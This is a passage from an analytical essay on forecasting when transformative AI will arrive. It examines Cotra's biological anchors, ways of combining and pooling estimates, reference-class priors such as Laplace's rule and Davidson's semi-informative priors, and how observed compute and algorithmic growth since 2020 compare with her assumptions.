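| Genome | Yes | 10 times | 9 to 11 years |
| Neural network, all three horizons | Yes | About 60 times | 16 to 19 years |
| Evolution | No | 10 times if the worms' figure rises too | 9 to 11 years if the worms' figure rises too |

The delays assume that effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year. At 10.7-fold a year, they would be a little over half as long. The neural network anchors move furthest because the model's speed also affects the amount of training data in Cotra's formula. With her central exponent of 0.8, each tenfold increase in speed adds 1.8 orders of magnitude to the requirement, which she rounds to about two.

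The scaling law, which relates the number of training examples to the number of parameters, affects four of the anchors unequally. Researchers fit the law to existing networks, which are much closer in size to the genome than to the brain. If they fitted it at a billion parameters and the true exponent is 1.0 instead of 0.8, correcting the exponent would raise the neural network anchors by about 1.1 orders of magnitude and hardly change the genome anchor.

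All six anchors also assume 2020 algorithms. Cotra used one distribution for how much better or worse machine designs are than brains, which affects the neural network, genome and evolution anchors. For the lifetime anchor, she chose a larger adjustment by judgement. She then widened the lifetime and evolution anchors by the same amount, about five orders of magnitude, skewing the lifetime anchor upwards and the evolution anchor downwards. If she misjudged how well machine designs compare with nature's, several anchors would be wrong in the same direction.

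#### A brain a hundred thousand times faster

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, object that all of the estimates rest on a single narrow figure for the brain, about 10^15 FLOP/s. They think the brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s. They argue that a real neuron is much more complicated than a unit in an artificial network, and cite an experiment in which researchers needed about 1,000 artificial units to reproduce the signals of one brain cell. This adds about three orders of magnitude to their estimate. They also argue that a neuron computes perhaps 100 times a second, whether or not it fires, and compare counting only the firings to estimating the size of a computer file by counting only its ones. This adds two more orders of magnitude.

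The experiment shows that imitating a neuron's signals in detail can take a lot of computation, but engineers may not need that detail. Simulating the physics of a transistor also takes many operations, although the transistor only has to switch on and off. The figure therefore does not show the minimum computation a machine would need, and neither do Carlsmith's estimates.

They are also only partly right that every anchor rests on the human brain, since Cotra's figure for evolution depends on nematodes. But she seems to have reached her estimate of 10^4 FLOP/s for a nematode in much the same way, since she allowed roughly one operation per second for each of its about 7,500 synapses. If synapses in general do far more than this, the nematode figure is too low as well. The experiment used a type of cell common in the human brain, so it is weaker evidence about worms.

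Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the training requirement at 10^30 to 10^35 FLOP, mostly below the median of Cotra's combined distribution, although the objection sounds as if it should make the forecast much later. They reach the low end by taking the lifetime anchor almost literally. A brain running at 10^21 FLOP/s for a billion seconds performs 10^30 FLOP, and they do not multiply this by 1,000 as Cotra did. The high end comes from correcting a chip company's estimate of the cost of training a brain-sized model. Their forecast of a less than 1% chance by 2043 depends more on factors such as the cost of running the finished system and the need for nearly a dozen separate steps to go well.

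One of their reasons for trusting the lifetime anchor is that people learn from one lifetime of experience. Evolution prepares the brain first, but it passes on the results through a genome of only a few billion bits, which they think is too few to hold the results of vastly more computation than a brain performs. This does not follow, because even a short password, which contains very little information, can take an enormous search to find.

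#### When sharing an input does harm

A mixture does not require the anchors to be independent. Each anchor's distribution can include all the uncertainty about the brain's speed, so they can all use the same uncertain figure. The danger is that the range for the brain is too narrow. Cotra's range of about 10^13 to 10^16 FLOP/s gives little weight to 10^20, and adding more anchors that use the same range cannot correct that.

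Shared inputs also affect how the forecast responds to new information. If neuroscientists established that the brain performs 10^20 FLOP/s, a forecaster using her method would have to move at least five of the six anchors upwards. If the anchors were independent, we would expect the discovery to change only one of them.

### What six related estimates are worth

For measurements of one quantity, there is a simple way to express how much their shared errors cost. If n estimates have the same standard deviation and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, their average is as good as the average of

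n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. This follows from the variance of the average, which is σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. When ρ is 0, the formula gives n, and when ρ is 1, it gives 1.

Six estimates whose errors correlate at 0.8 count as 1.2 independent estimates. If each is uncertain by three orders of magnitude, averaging them reduces the uncertainty to about 2.7 orders of magnitude, compared with about 1.2 if they were independent. Adding more estimates of the same kind would help little, because even an unlimited number would count as only 1.25 independent estimates.

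Nobody has measured the correlation between the anchors' errors, so 0.8 is only an example. At a correlation of 0.5, the six estimates would count as 1.7 independent ones, and at 0.2 as three. The formula does not apply directly to Cotra's mixture, because she never claims that averaging the anchors makes the forecast more precise. It does apply to a reader who finds her forecast more believable because six calculations went into it.

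Independent errors are also the reason why rough calculations can work surprisingly well. In a Fermi estimate, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, someone guesses an unfamiliar quantity by multiplying several more familiar ones. A classic example is the number of piano tuners in a city, which depends on the number of households, how many of them own a piano, how often people have pianos tuned, and so on. If there are five factors and each guess is typically wrong by a factor of two, the worst combination is wrong by a factor of 32. But some guesses will be too high and others too low. On a logarithmic scale, each error is about 0.3 orders of magnitude, and five independent ones typically add up to

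0.3 × √5 ≈ 0.67 orders of magnitude

The typical total error is a factor of about 4.7 if the five errors are independent, but about 24 if they correlate at 0.8, because the guesses then mostly go wrong in the same direction.

Each of Cotra's neural network anchors is a Fermi estimate in this sense, since she multiplies the model's speed by the horizon and the number of examples. Some of the errors may well cancel, but a mistake about the model's speed enters the calculation nearly twice, and the horizon alone could be wrong by several orders of magnitude. If one factor is wrong by a factor of a million and four others by a factor of two, the product will typically be wrong by a factor of about a million. The six anchors, however, are alternatives to each other. A forecaster adds their probabilities rather than multiplying their amounts, so an anchor that is too high does not correct one that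 is too low.

### Adding distributions or multiplying them

David Roodman, who reviewed the draft in April 2020, thought Cotra should have combined the anchors differently. In a summary reproduced in *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, he argues that the anchors contradict one another although they are all supposed to measure the same thing. Because they should agree, he thinks mixing them throws away useful information. The Bayesian way to combine several uncertain measurements of one value is to multiply their distributions and rescale the result so that the probabilities add up to 1. For two normal distributions, the mean of the result is the average of their means, weighted toward the more precise measurement.

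Statisticians also use a compromise between adding and multiplying, called the logarithmic or geometric pool. The three rules for two distributions are

- weighted sum, or linear pool: p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂
- geometric pool: p ∝ p₁^w₁ × p₂^w₂
- product: p ∝ p₁ × p₂

where the weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 1, and ∝ means that the result still has to be rescaled. The table applies the rules to two anchors centred on 10^28 and 10^41 FLOP, the medians for a lifetime and for evolution. Each has a normal distribution on the logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude.

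| Rule | Median with equal weights | Range holding 90% of the probability | Chance of a requirement between 10^33 and 10^36 | Median if the lower anchor gets 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 10^34.5 | 10^24 to 10^45 | 4% | 10^29.7 |
| Geometric pool | 10^34.5 | 10^30 to 10^39 | 38% | 10^31.9 |
| Product | 10^34.5 | 10^31 to 10^38 | 52% | No weights |

All three rules give the same median when the weights are equal, but the distributions differ in nearly every other respect. The probability that the requirement exceeds 10^41 FLOP is 25% under the weighted sum, 1.5% under the geometric pool and about 0.1% under the product. Multiplying puts most of the probability in a region that is very unlikely under each anchor alone. Roodman acknowledged that this looks weird and explained that the result centres on "the least unlikely estimate" given both sources.

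In this example, the median of the weighted sum is sensitive to the weights because it lies in a gap with hardly any probability. Raising the lower anchor's weight from 50% to 55% reduces this median by about 2.5 orders of magnitude, but reduces the geometric pool's median by only 0.65. Cotra's median is less sensitive because the other four anchors in her forecast fill most of the gap.

Several commenters rejected Roodman's argument. One pointed out that the first transformative AI cannot have both a short horizon and a long one, so requiring those anchors to agree makes no sense. Multiplying would be correct if the anchors were different sources of information about the same requirement, but they describe different ways the requirement might come about. Another called Cotra's approach Bayesian model averaging, the standard name for weighting rival models by their probabilities.

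The commenters are right about the arithmetic, and the shared inputs are another reason not to multiply. The product of two identical distributions is narrower than either, as though the second had added information. Multiplying five anchors that all use the same estimate of the brain would count that estimate five times. A geometric pool doesn't have this problem, because two identical distributions combine into the same distribution. It could suit two forecasters who have each considered all the evidence and reached different conclusions about the requirement, but it is a poor fit for anchors that each assume something different about what the requirement depends on.

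Roodman did not insist on multiplying, though. He mainly wanted forecasters to look for the most plausible way to reconcile the anchors. His own proposal has two levels of training. In the inner level, a single network learns as an animal does while it grows up. In the outer level, researchers search for better designs as evolution did, and each step of that search can require a whole training run. In its simplest form,

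total FLOP = FLOP per training run × number of designs tried

Lifetime learning and evolution then become two parts of one calculation rather than competing estimates. Forecasters could study each part separately, and independent errors might partly cancel, as they do in a Fermi estimate. They would still have to estimate how many designs researchers need to try, and the evolution anchor gives only a very loose upper limit for that number.

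### Do the extremes cancel?

Alexander argues in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that the odder anchors make little difference because the highest and lowest ones cancel out. He writes that keeping only the most plausible one, the medium-horizon anchor, barely changes the model's estimates. He acknowledges that landing near the right value might have been luck.

A rough calculation confirms this for the median. The table compares Cotra's full set of weights with the medium-horizon anchor alone, assuming that every anchor has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude.

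| | All of Cotra's weights | Medium-horizon anchor only |
|---|---|---|
| Median requirement | 10^35 FLOP | 3 × 10^34 FLOP |
| Chance that 10^30 FLOP is enough | 14% | 7% |
| Chance that the requirement exceeds 10^40 FLOP | 21% | 3% |

The medians are about a year apart if effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year. But removing the other anchors halves the chance of a very low requirement and cuts the chance of a very high one to about a seventh of what it was. These changes matter to anyone using the forecast to judge how soon or how late human-level AI could plausibly arrive.

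The medians agree because Cotra's weights are balanced, with 35% on each side of the medium-horizon anchor. She could imagine someone giving only a third of the probability to the long-horizon anchor and everything below it. If that person moved the rest of the weight to the evolution anchor, the median would rise to nearly 10^40 FLOP, which would be reached about eight years later at the same rate of growth.

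Keeping a single anchor also requires knowing which one to keep. Alexander reports a guess by the AI Futures team, a group of AI forecasters, that AI systems will need a time horizon of a few weeks to a few months before they can substantially speed up their own improvement. If the effective horizon in training has to be equally long, which is far from certain, Cotra's formula gives a requirement of about 10^36 to 10^37 FLOP. That is 1.5 to 2.5 orders of magnitude above the medium-horizon median, but still well within her mixture.

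The short-horizon and long-horizon medians are seven orders of magnitude apart, a gap that would take nearly 13 years to cross at 3.6-fold annual growth and about seven at 10.7-fold. Alexander therefore goes too far in adding that the differences between horizons hardly matter when developers have twelve orders of magnitude to cross.

A sceptic can accept all of these numbers and still object that the extreme anchors show a flaw in the method. If a valuer gave a house a 10% chance of being worth a dollar and a 10% chance of being worth a trillion, a buyer would question how the valuer had reached the other figures, even if the median looked reasonable. On this view, anyone who thinks the computation in nematodes is relevant to building AI has probably made bad judgements elsewhere too.

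The strength of this objection depends on how the evolution anchor is used. One of Roodman's critics defended it as a soft upper bound, which can be far too high and still be useful. But Cotra also uses it as a hypothesis in the mixture, centred on 10^41 FLOP, so half of its probability lies above that amount. A forecaster who believes that 10^41 would almost certainly be enough should put most of that probability lower. In the example above, removing both the evolution anchor and the 10% reserved for even higher requirements lowers the median by only about 1.3 orders of magnitude, equivalent to a little over two years.

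The doubt about her judgement is harder to dismiss, because the medium-horizon anchor depends on some of the same judgements as the others, including the estimate of the brain and the comparison between machines and nature. It also uses a very uncertain horizon. An absurd result elsewhere in the model would be a good reason to recheck these inputs, but neither that result nor a sensible median would show whether they are right.

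## How to choose between competing reference classes

Someone who distrusts a forecaster's calculations can instead look at how similar cases have turned out. Those cases are the reference class, and the share that succeeded gives a probability for the new one. But every event belongs to many classes, and their success rates differ. An insurer estimating the chance that a 60-year-old runner who smokes will live to 80 gets three different figures from the records of runners, smokers and everybody aged 60, even if all the records are accurate.

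Philosophers call this the reference class problem. They often treat it as fatal to frequentism, the view that a probability is a frequency among similar cases. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that rival views face their own versions of it, including subjectivism, which treats a probability as someone's degree of belief. So a forecaster cannot avoid the problem by saying that "50% by 2050" only expresses her own confidence. *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case* (2023) similarly concludes that the hard part is deciding which objective considerations should constrain a degree of belief.

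Human-level AI belongs to at least four classes that forecasters have used:

- Projects with as much computation as a brain. By Moravec's estimate of the brain, supercomputers reached that level in 2008, and none has produced human-level AI.
- Repeats of evolution. The only known run succeeded, though nobody would have been around to observe a failure.
- Technologies that a scientific field has sought for a long time. Many of them arrived, often after most of a century.
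- Forecasts made by counting computation. Every forecast of this kind whose date has passed was wrong.

The success rates run from zero to 100%.

### Years or orders of magnitude?

Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of an event from a run of past trials and nothing else. It assumes that every trial has the same unknown chance of success, and that at the outset any value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After n failures, the chance of at least one success in the next m trials is

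m/(n + m + 1)

Most accounts date AI research from a meeting at Dartmouth in 1956. If each year since then counts as a trial, there have been 70 failures by 2026, and the chance of success in the next ten years is 10/81, or about 12%. If each tenfold increase in computation counts as a trial instead, with 20 failures so far and ten more trials in the same decade, the chance is 10/31, or about 32%.

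These counts are illustrative, but 20 is reasonable if we start from the amount of computation a dollar bought in 1956. By 2020, computation had become 10^11 times cheaper and developers had spent about $4.6 million on training GPT-3. Together these make nearly 18 orders of magnitude, and growth since then has added a few more. Ten more in a decade assumes faster growth, with effective compute increasing tenfold every year. At 3.6-fold a year, there would be between five and six more trials, and the chance would be about 21%.

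After so many failures, the size of the unit hardly matters. Counting months instead of years gives 12.5% instead of 12%. The choice of quantity matters more, because the formula roughly divides the amount still to come by the total, past and future. Ten years is a small part of the time since 1956, but ten orders of magnitude would be a third of all the growth in computation. To choose between 12% and 32%, a forecaster has to decide whether AI research advances with time or with computation, and Laplace's rule doesn't help with that decision.

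### Semi-informative priors

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), another report for Open Philanthropy, is the most careful attempt to forecast from reference classes. A prior is the probability someone holds before looking at a particular body of evidence. Davidson imagines a person isolated since 1956 who receives only yearly updates on the resources going into AI research and the news that nobody has yet built artificial general intelligence (AGI). He defines AGI as programs that can perform virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He asks what probability this person should give to AGI by 2036.

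Laplace's rule, applied to the 64 years up to 2020, gives 20%. Davidson rejects that answer because the rule starts with a 50% chance of success in the first year and a 91% chance within ten. The ten-year figure also depends on the length of a trial, and is 83% with two-year trials and 99% with monthly ones. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed that fast, and a rule that was far too optimistic in 1956 is still too optimistic after being updated on the failures since then.

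His remedy is to choose the chance of success on the first trial. If that chance is 1/N, and the other settings stay as they are in Laplace's rule, the formula becomes

m/(N + n + m − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2. Davidson gets N from four reference classes, and his central choice is 300, which gives about a 4% chance of human-level AI by 2036. The larger N is, the less the failures so far matter, since someone who always expected a long wait learns little from 64 years of waiting.

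| Reference class | What Davidson counted or assumed | First-trial probability | Chance of AGI by 2036 | How informative he found the class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 11 successes, taking a median of 75 years | At least 1/3000; estimates of 1/300 and 1/50 | At least 0.5%; 4% and 12% | Most |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Two in history | Below 1/130 | Below 8% | Somewhat |
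| High-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Ten attempts, with fewer than 0.5 successes expected in ten years | Below 1/100 | Below 9% | Weakly |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | How often an open conjecture is resolved in a given year | About 1/170 | 6% | Least |

The best data come from the mathematical conjectures, which Davidson considers the least relevant class. The most relevant class is a list of successes, so it omits any field that worked for 75 years without succeeding. He tried to correct for this with the more conservative estimate of 1/300. He calls all four arguments fairly weak and says that a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

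Changing the definition of a trial makes a comparable difference. Davidson's central estimate is 4% when each trial is a calendar year, 8% when each trial is a 1% increase in the total years of work that AI researchers have done, and 15% when each trial is a 1% increase in the computation behind the largest AI system. The 8% estimate is higher than the 4% estimate because AI has been growing faster than most fields. The number of peer-reviewed AI papers grew by about 11% a year over two decades, while the effective number of researchers in the United States grew by about 4% a year over most of a century.

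For the computation version, Davidson borrowed two of the biological figures in Cotra's report. If he assumes an even chance of AGI by the time developers use as much computation as a brain performs in a childhood, 10^24 FLOP, the chance by 2036 is 12%. If he uses evolution's 10^41 FLOP, the chance is 18%. The higher requirement gives a higher probability because he starts counting failed trials later. In the childhood version, he counts all the growth in computation since 1956 as failed trials. In the evolution version, he starts at 10^21 FLOP, roughly what it takes to run a brain-sized system for two weeks of debugging, so he counts very few failures. Davidson reports that this late start alone raises the evolution version's probability from about 12% to 18%. The decision about when serious attempts began therefore affects the forecast more here than a difference of 17 orders of magnitude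 in the anchor.

An early start date can lower the estimated chance of AGI. If we count every year since 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have been trying to automate their work since then, the chance by 2036 falls to about 0.2%. Davidson thinks this gives ancient years too much weight, because far less technological progress happened in an ancient year than in a modern one. When he weights the years by population, economic growth or technological progress, the whole period before 1956 counts as only 139 to 220 modern years, and the chance is between 1% and 7%. A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* instead counted people who are interested in the timing of AI. If their number grows exponentially, most of them live near the end of the period, and a typical one lives about one doubling before AGI.

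Davidson's overall estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 is 8%, within a range of 1% to 18%. He gets it by weighting the different versions, including a 10% weight on AGI being impossible, and he chose the weights by intuition.

One reader of Epoch AI's summary of the framework, *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, objected that the idea of a first trial makes no sense, and called the result useless. Research is indeed unlike a series of coin tosses with the same chance of heads each time. Davidson tested how much this matters by modelling AGI as several steps that researchers must complete in order. After a few decades, the yearly chances in this model and his original one agreed to within a factor of two, provided that both gave the same chance of success in the first 100 years. The reader also doubted that anyone could choose a sensible first-trial probability.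 This objection is harder to answer, since Davidson himself says that no other input affects the result as much.

A bigger limitation is that the person in isolation never hears how good the systems are. In 2021 Davidson thought this made his near-term probabilities too high, because the best systems were far from AGI. By 2026 this missing information could easily make them too low. With N at 300, six more years without AGI reduce the chance for the next year from 1/364 to 1/370, whether AI systems improved enormously in those years or not at all.

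### Thirty years away

Davidson's classes contain technologies, whereas Yudkowsky puts Cotra's report in a class of forecasts that estimated the brain's computing power and extended a hardware trend to get a date. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* starts with Moravec, who studied the retina and concluded that the whole brain performs about 10^13 operations a second. Moravec expected supercomputers to reach that speed around 2010, and human-level AI to follow at about the same time. He reasoned that even two tenfold errors in the same direction would move the date by only about seven years. The hardware arrived in 2008, two years early, but human-level AI did not follow as he expected.

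The inventor Ray Kurzweil used a higher figure for the brain, 2 × 10^16 calculations a second, and projected in 2001 that a $1,000 machine would match it by 2023. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge told a NASA audience in 1993 that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years. He said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

In the same speech, Vinge mentioned an observation by the writer Charles Platt. Yudkowsky states it as a law that any forecast of strong AI puts it thirty years away. Cotra's median, published in 2020, was about 2050. Yudkowsky takes the match as a sign that her model had enough adjustable inputs to produce whatever date felt right.

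Karnofsky disputes Platt's law in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. Matthew Barnett had collected past predictions and judged that they more or less confirmed the law, at least by the standards of a half-joking law. Karnofsky thought a line fitted to the same data would not be very close to Platt's, and would have predicted a date for Bio Anchors more than thirty years out. His own median was 40 years away, and he knew several people who had read Cotra's report and settled on 15 years or less.

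Surveys of researchers fit the law only loosely. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, compared machine learning researchers' answers from 2016 and 2019. They also cite a count of around 1,300 public predictions up to 2018, and 19 surveys, the earliest from 1972.

| Forecast | Made in | Date given | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, human-level AI | 1988 | About 2010 | 22 |
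| Vinge, superhuman AI | 1993 | 2005 to 2030 | 12 to 37 |
| Kurzweil, brain-speed machine for $1,000 | 2001 | 2023 | 22 |
| Machine learning researchers, even chance | 2016 | 2058 | 42 |
| Machine learning researchers, even chance | 2019 | 2060 | 41 |
| Cotra, even chance of transformative AI | 2020 | About 2050 | 30 |

If AI were always thirty years off, the forecast date would move one year later with every year that passed. The researchers' date moved two years later in about three years, which is close to that rate. But when Zhang and colleagues resurveyed 49 people who had also answered in 2016, the group's combined date had moved 14 years, from 2062 to 2076. The group was so small that this change was not statistically significant. Forecasts also depended on the wording of the question. Researchers asked for the year by which AI would have a given probability gave timelines 57% shorter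 than those asked for its probability within a set number of years. That difference would turn a 40-year forecast into one of about 17 years, so it is hard to say which number the law should be tested against.

Some later forecasts do not fit the law at all. For example, Marius Hobbhahn's revised median of 2030 or earlier was at most seven years ahead. The law is most accurate when stated loosely, as a tendency for forecasters to say "a few decades". Karnofsky accepts this pattern but does not find it damaging, because given his own estimate of the date, "a few decades" has been a good answer for the last few decades.

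#### Was Moravec's forecast a bad one?

Counting failures is a biased way to judge this class. Until someone builds human-level AI, every forecast whose date has passed is wrong, however good its method, and the forecasts that may prove right are still open. Vinge's window, for example, runs until 2030. A fairer measure is how far off each forecast was and how the alternatives did.

Karnofsky thinks Moravec does well by that measure compared with the conventional view that human-level AI can be ignored. Given his own median of about 2060, he found Moravec's 1988 forecast of 2010 to 2020 impressive for a technology with no roadmap. The forecast looks better still if Yudkowsky is right to expect AI much sooner than Karnofsky does. Karnofsky denies that belonging to the same class as Moravec's forecast counts against Bio Anchors, but adds that none of this shows Bio Anchors is correct.

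How accurate Moravec's 1988 forecast looks depends on when human-level AI arrives and which forecast it is compared with. He predicted a wait of 22 years. Suppose someone else had predicted 200. If human-level AI arrives in 2030, the wait will have been 42 years, and Moravec will have been off by a factor of 1.9 and the other forecaster by 4.8. If it arrives in 2060, the wait will have been 72 years, and Moravec will have been off by a factor of 3.3 and the other forecaster by 2.8, though Moravec will still have been much closer in years.

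Moravec's estimate of the brain also deserves less credit than Karnofsky's comparison suggests, because a forecast can beat the conventional view without a good method. In 1988, after 32 years of failure, Laplace's rule would have given an even chance of success by 2021. That date is already closer to the truth than Moravec's 2010, and producing it takes no knowledge of brains or computers. Davidson's calendar-year rule with N at 300 would have given a median more than 300 years away, a far larger error than Moravec's if human-level AI arrives this century.

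As of 2026, the hardware half of Moravec's method has held up, but the step from hardware to AI has given dates that were too early. This is only weak evidence that Cotra's date is also too early, since she allowed for the compute needed for training and he did not. How her own inputs have fared is a separate question, and there is better data on it.

Yudkowsky also uses the wider class of attempts to time any new technology, which he says almost never succeed more than about two years ahead. People foresaw powered flight and nuclear weapons but did not predict that they would arrive in 1903 and 1945, and two years beforehand some were still saying that success was 50 years away. This record gives forecasters as much reason to distrust a confident "not for decades" as a confident date.

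### Tests for a reference class

Forecasters who appeal to "the outside view" don't always have a reference class, so it is worth checking for one before testing it. The phrase originally meant prediction from a reference class, but Kokotajlo (2021) complains in *Taboo "Outside View"* that it has come to cover analogies, trend extrapolation, deference to experts, corrections for bias and plain intuition. When he asks people what they mean by it, some have a class with a dataset, and he gives Davidson's four as an example. Others are only reacting to how strange a claim sounds. One person told him that nobody has seen AGI take off, so any attempt to understand it must rely on the outside view. Kokotajlo thought this was exactly backwards, since the method would work much better if there had been many such cases to learn from.

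The most important test is whether the members of a class share the causes of the outcome. Machines that match the brain's computation make a better class than machines that match its 20 watts only if computation contributes more to intelligence than electricity does. By the same test, Cotra's forecast resembles Moravec's in relying on hardware trends but differs in how it treats training. One could object that forecasters need a theory of how AI develops to apply this test, and that people turn to reference classes because they do not trust such theories. The test can still eliminate bad classes. For example, few people would still use mathematical conjectures as a reference class for AGI after Davidson pointed out how little the two have in common.

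A class should also contain enough cases, which usually means making it less similar. If a class has k independent cases, a true success rate of p, and a rate that differs by b from the probability the forecaster actually wants, then the expected squared error is

p(1 − p)/k + b²

If the true success rate is 50%, an estimate from four perfectly matched cases has a typical error of 25 percentage points. An estimate from a hundred cases whose success rate is 20 points off has a typical error of about 21 points, so the larger class is slightly better. If the rate is 30 points off, the typical error is about 30 points and the smaller class is better. Nobody knows how far off the rate would be for human-level AI. The cases may not be independent either. Moravec, Vinge and Kurzweil all relied on the same hardware trend, so their three forecasts provide less evidence than three independent ones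 would.

Insurers can avoid this problem by making many predictions and seeing which classes predict well. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale*, a 2025 paper in the philosophy of science, argues that statistical tools can keep the problem small when someone has to estimate many probabilities at once, but cannot solve it for an individual case. That limit would apply to forecasts of human-level AI, because its arrival is an individual case.

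A reference class also deserves more weight if the forecaster chose it before knowing what forecast it would produce. Platt's law does well by this standard because it was in circulation decades before Cotra's report. Davidson's classes do less well. He acknowledges that he picked his four classes because he could extract a number from them, without claiming that they were the most relevant, and that he sometimes adjusted his inputs when the resulting probability seemed unreasonable. But a class chosen in advance can still be irrelevant, and a strict ban on later changes would force forecasters to ignore what they learn. Someone who had committed in 1988 to counting only the computation needed to run a brain would have had to keep leaving out the computation needed for training.

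The remaining test is to check each rule against the past. In 1956, Laplace's rule implied only about a 1.5% chance that researchers would still be without AGI in 2020. Davidson's first-trial probability of 1/300 implied an 82% chance, so the failure to date favours it over Laplace's rule by more than 50 to 1. A first-trial probability of 1/3000 implied a 98% chance. The record is therefore strong evidence against Laplace's rule but barely distinguishes between the other two, even though 1/300 gives about a 4% chance of AGI by 2036 and 1/3000 gives 0.5%.

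Other technologies could supply the missing data. A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* noted that the same prior should apply to anything else in the same classes, such as mind reading, fully immersive virtual reality or treatments that extend life faster than people age. If the prior implies that several of these will arrive within a decade, something is wrong with it. Davidson made a rough version of this check with his class of attempts under way in 2020, though he puts little trust in the exact limits he derived from it.

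A forecaster who cannot choose between classes can give each a weight and update the weights as trials fail, as Davidson does. Suppose she starts with equal weights on first-trial probabilities of 1/2, 1/300 and 1/3000. After 64 failures, the weight on 1/2 is below 1%, the other two weights are about 45% and 54%, and the combined chance of human-level AI by 2036 is 2.4%. If she drops 1/2 and initially favours 1/300 over 1/3000 by nine to one, the chance is 3.8%, and if she reverses those starting weights, it is 0.8%.

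## What happened to the 2020 forecast

Cotra's forecast runs to 2100, but it depends on how fast spending would grow and hardware and algorithms would improve in the 2020s, and enough time has passed to check those assumptions. Scott Alexander checked them in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026). He thinks a median in the 2050s is no longer plausible. He says forecasts now range from the late 2020s to the 2040s, except among people who expect current methods to reach a dead end. But he attributes most of the error to a single input and thinks the rest of the model held up very well.

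### Growth was much faster than Cotra assumed

Alexander relies on a report card that John Crox published in 2025. It graded Tom Davidson's later version of Cotra's model, but most of Crox's criticisms apply to hers too. The observed figures in the table come mainly from Epoch AI.

| Input | Cotra's assumption, yearly growth | Observed yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest training run | 1.4 times after 2025 | About 2.5 times |
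| Computation per dollar | 1.3 times | 1.35 to 1.6 times |
| Length of training runs | None | 1.4 times |
| Computation in the largest training run | 1.9 times | 3.6 to 5 times |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3 times | About 3 times |
| Effective compute | 2.5 times | 11 to 12 times |

The observed rows overlap slightly, because spending on a training run includes the cost of running it for longer. Alexander uses the lower totals, 3.6 for computation and 10.7 for effective compute. On those figures, the annual growth factor for effective compute was about 4.3 times the one Cotra's trends imply. Algorithmic progress accounts for a factor of 2.3, longer training runs for 1.4, and spending and hardware together for the remaining 1.3.

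Algorithms therefore explain a little over half of the shortfall, measured in orders of magnitude. Their share is larger in Alexander's account, because he says Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year. That figure may include the faster rise in spending that she forecast before 2025, or it may be a mistake, since it matches his figure for the observed growth in computation.

Cotra underestimated how fast spending would grow, but the level she predicted was about right. She expected the largest training run of 2025 to cost $1 billion, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released that year, cost about $400 million by one estimate. Her prediction was good given that the most expensive published run had cost around $1 million when she made it.

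Cotra left out the length of training runs. Epoch AI finds that run length has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and has supplied roughly a third of the growth in training computation since 2018. Runs longer than about nine months probably don't make economic sense, and on current trends developers will reach that limit around 2027. Part of the growth she missed may therefore stop soon, unless developers make up for it by using more chips.

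### Where the algorithmic figure came from

Cotra said she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. She relied on an image recognition study by Hernandez and Brown, which also reported that commercial software for a standard set of optimisation problems had doubled in speed every 13 months over two decades. She also had Christiano's reading of an older survey of six fields, which suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months.

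She then chose a slower rate than most of these figures suggest, partly because of the worry that image recognition was unusually easy to optimise. She also thought a transformative model might need separate advances in vision, language and the control of movement. She said there was "massive room for judgment" in choosing the rate and expected many readers to use a different one.

This adjustment explains only part of the error, because a halving every 16 months is a yearly gain of about 1.7-fold, still well short of threefold. Alexander attributes the rest to a tenfold difference in measured progress between easy and hard tasks. Matching an old image classifier was easy, so researchers had already found most of the available savings, while the most advanced systems still had a lot of room to improve. The threefold figure may also change, since current estimates vary widely.

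When Cotra revised her forecast in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), a reader asked in the comments whether she still assumed a halving every 2.5 years, since newer data suggested one every year.

Alexander thinks a formal test of how the forecast responds to each input might have exposed the problem. Cotra's main forecast gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median of a typical forecast today. Barnett's objection to using a single guess for each growth rate looks good in retrospect, though he expected the correction to make the forecast later. In the earlier example of that objection, the growth rate varied by about 35%, but the observed rate, in orders of magnitude per year, was about 160% higher than Cotra's later trends imply.

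### Davidson's model and Crox's recalculation

In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), Davidson keeps Cotra's basic arithmetic but drops the assumption that algorithms and hardware improve at steady rates. He instead uses growth models from economics, in which progress depends on how much research people do and speeds up when AI systems can take over some of the research.

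Davidson mainly asked how long it would take to go from AI that can readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that can do all of them. His best guess, according to the abstract on Open Philanthropy's website, is that the second kind of AI needs 10,000 times more effective compute than the first. According to Alexander, Davidson's changes moved the median date for AGI from 2053 to 2043.

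Alexander reports that Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into this model and got 2030. Alexander treats the result as evidence that the forecast went wrong because of Cotra's growth rates, above all the one for algorithms. But Crox also changed the compute requirement, which matters at least as much. Crox started from a date of about 2040 for AI that can automate the whole economy.

| What Crox changed | Date of full automation |
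|---|---|
| Nothing | About 2040 |
| Growth rates only | Late 2034 |
| Compute requirement only | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

His average forecast is 2030, because he also considered scenarios in which growth slows. They range from 2026 to 2035.

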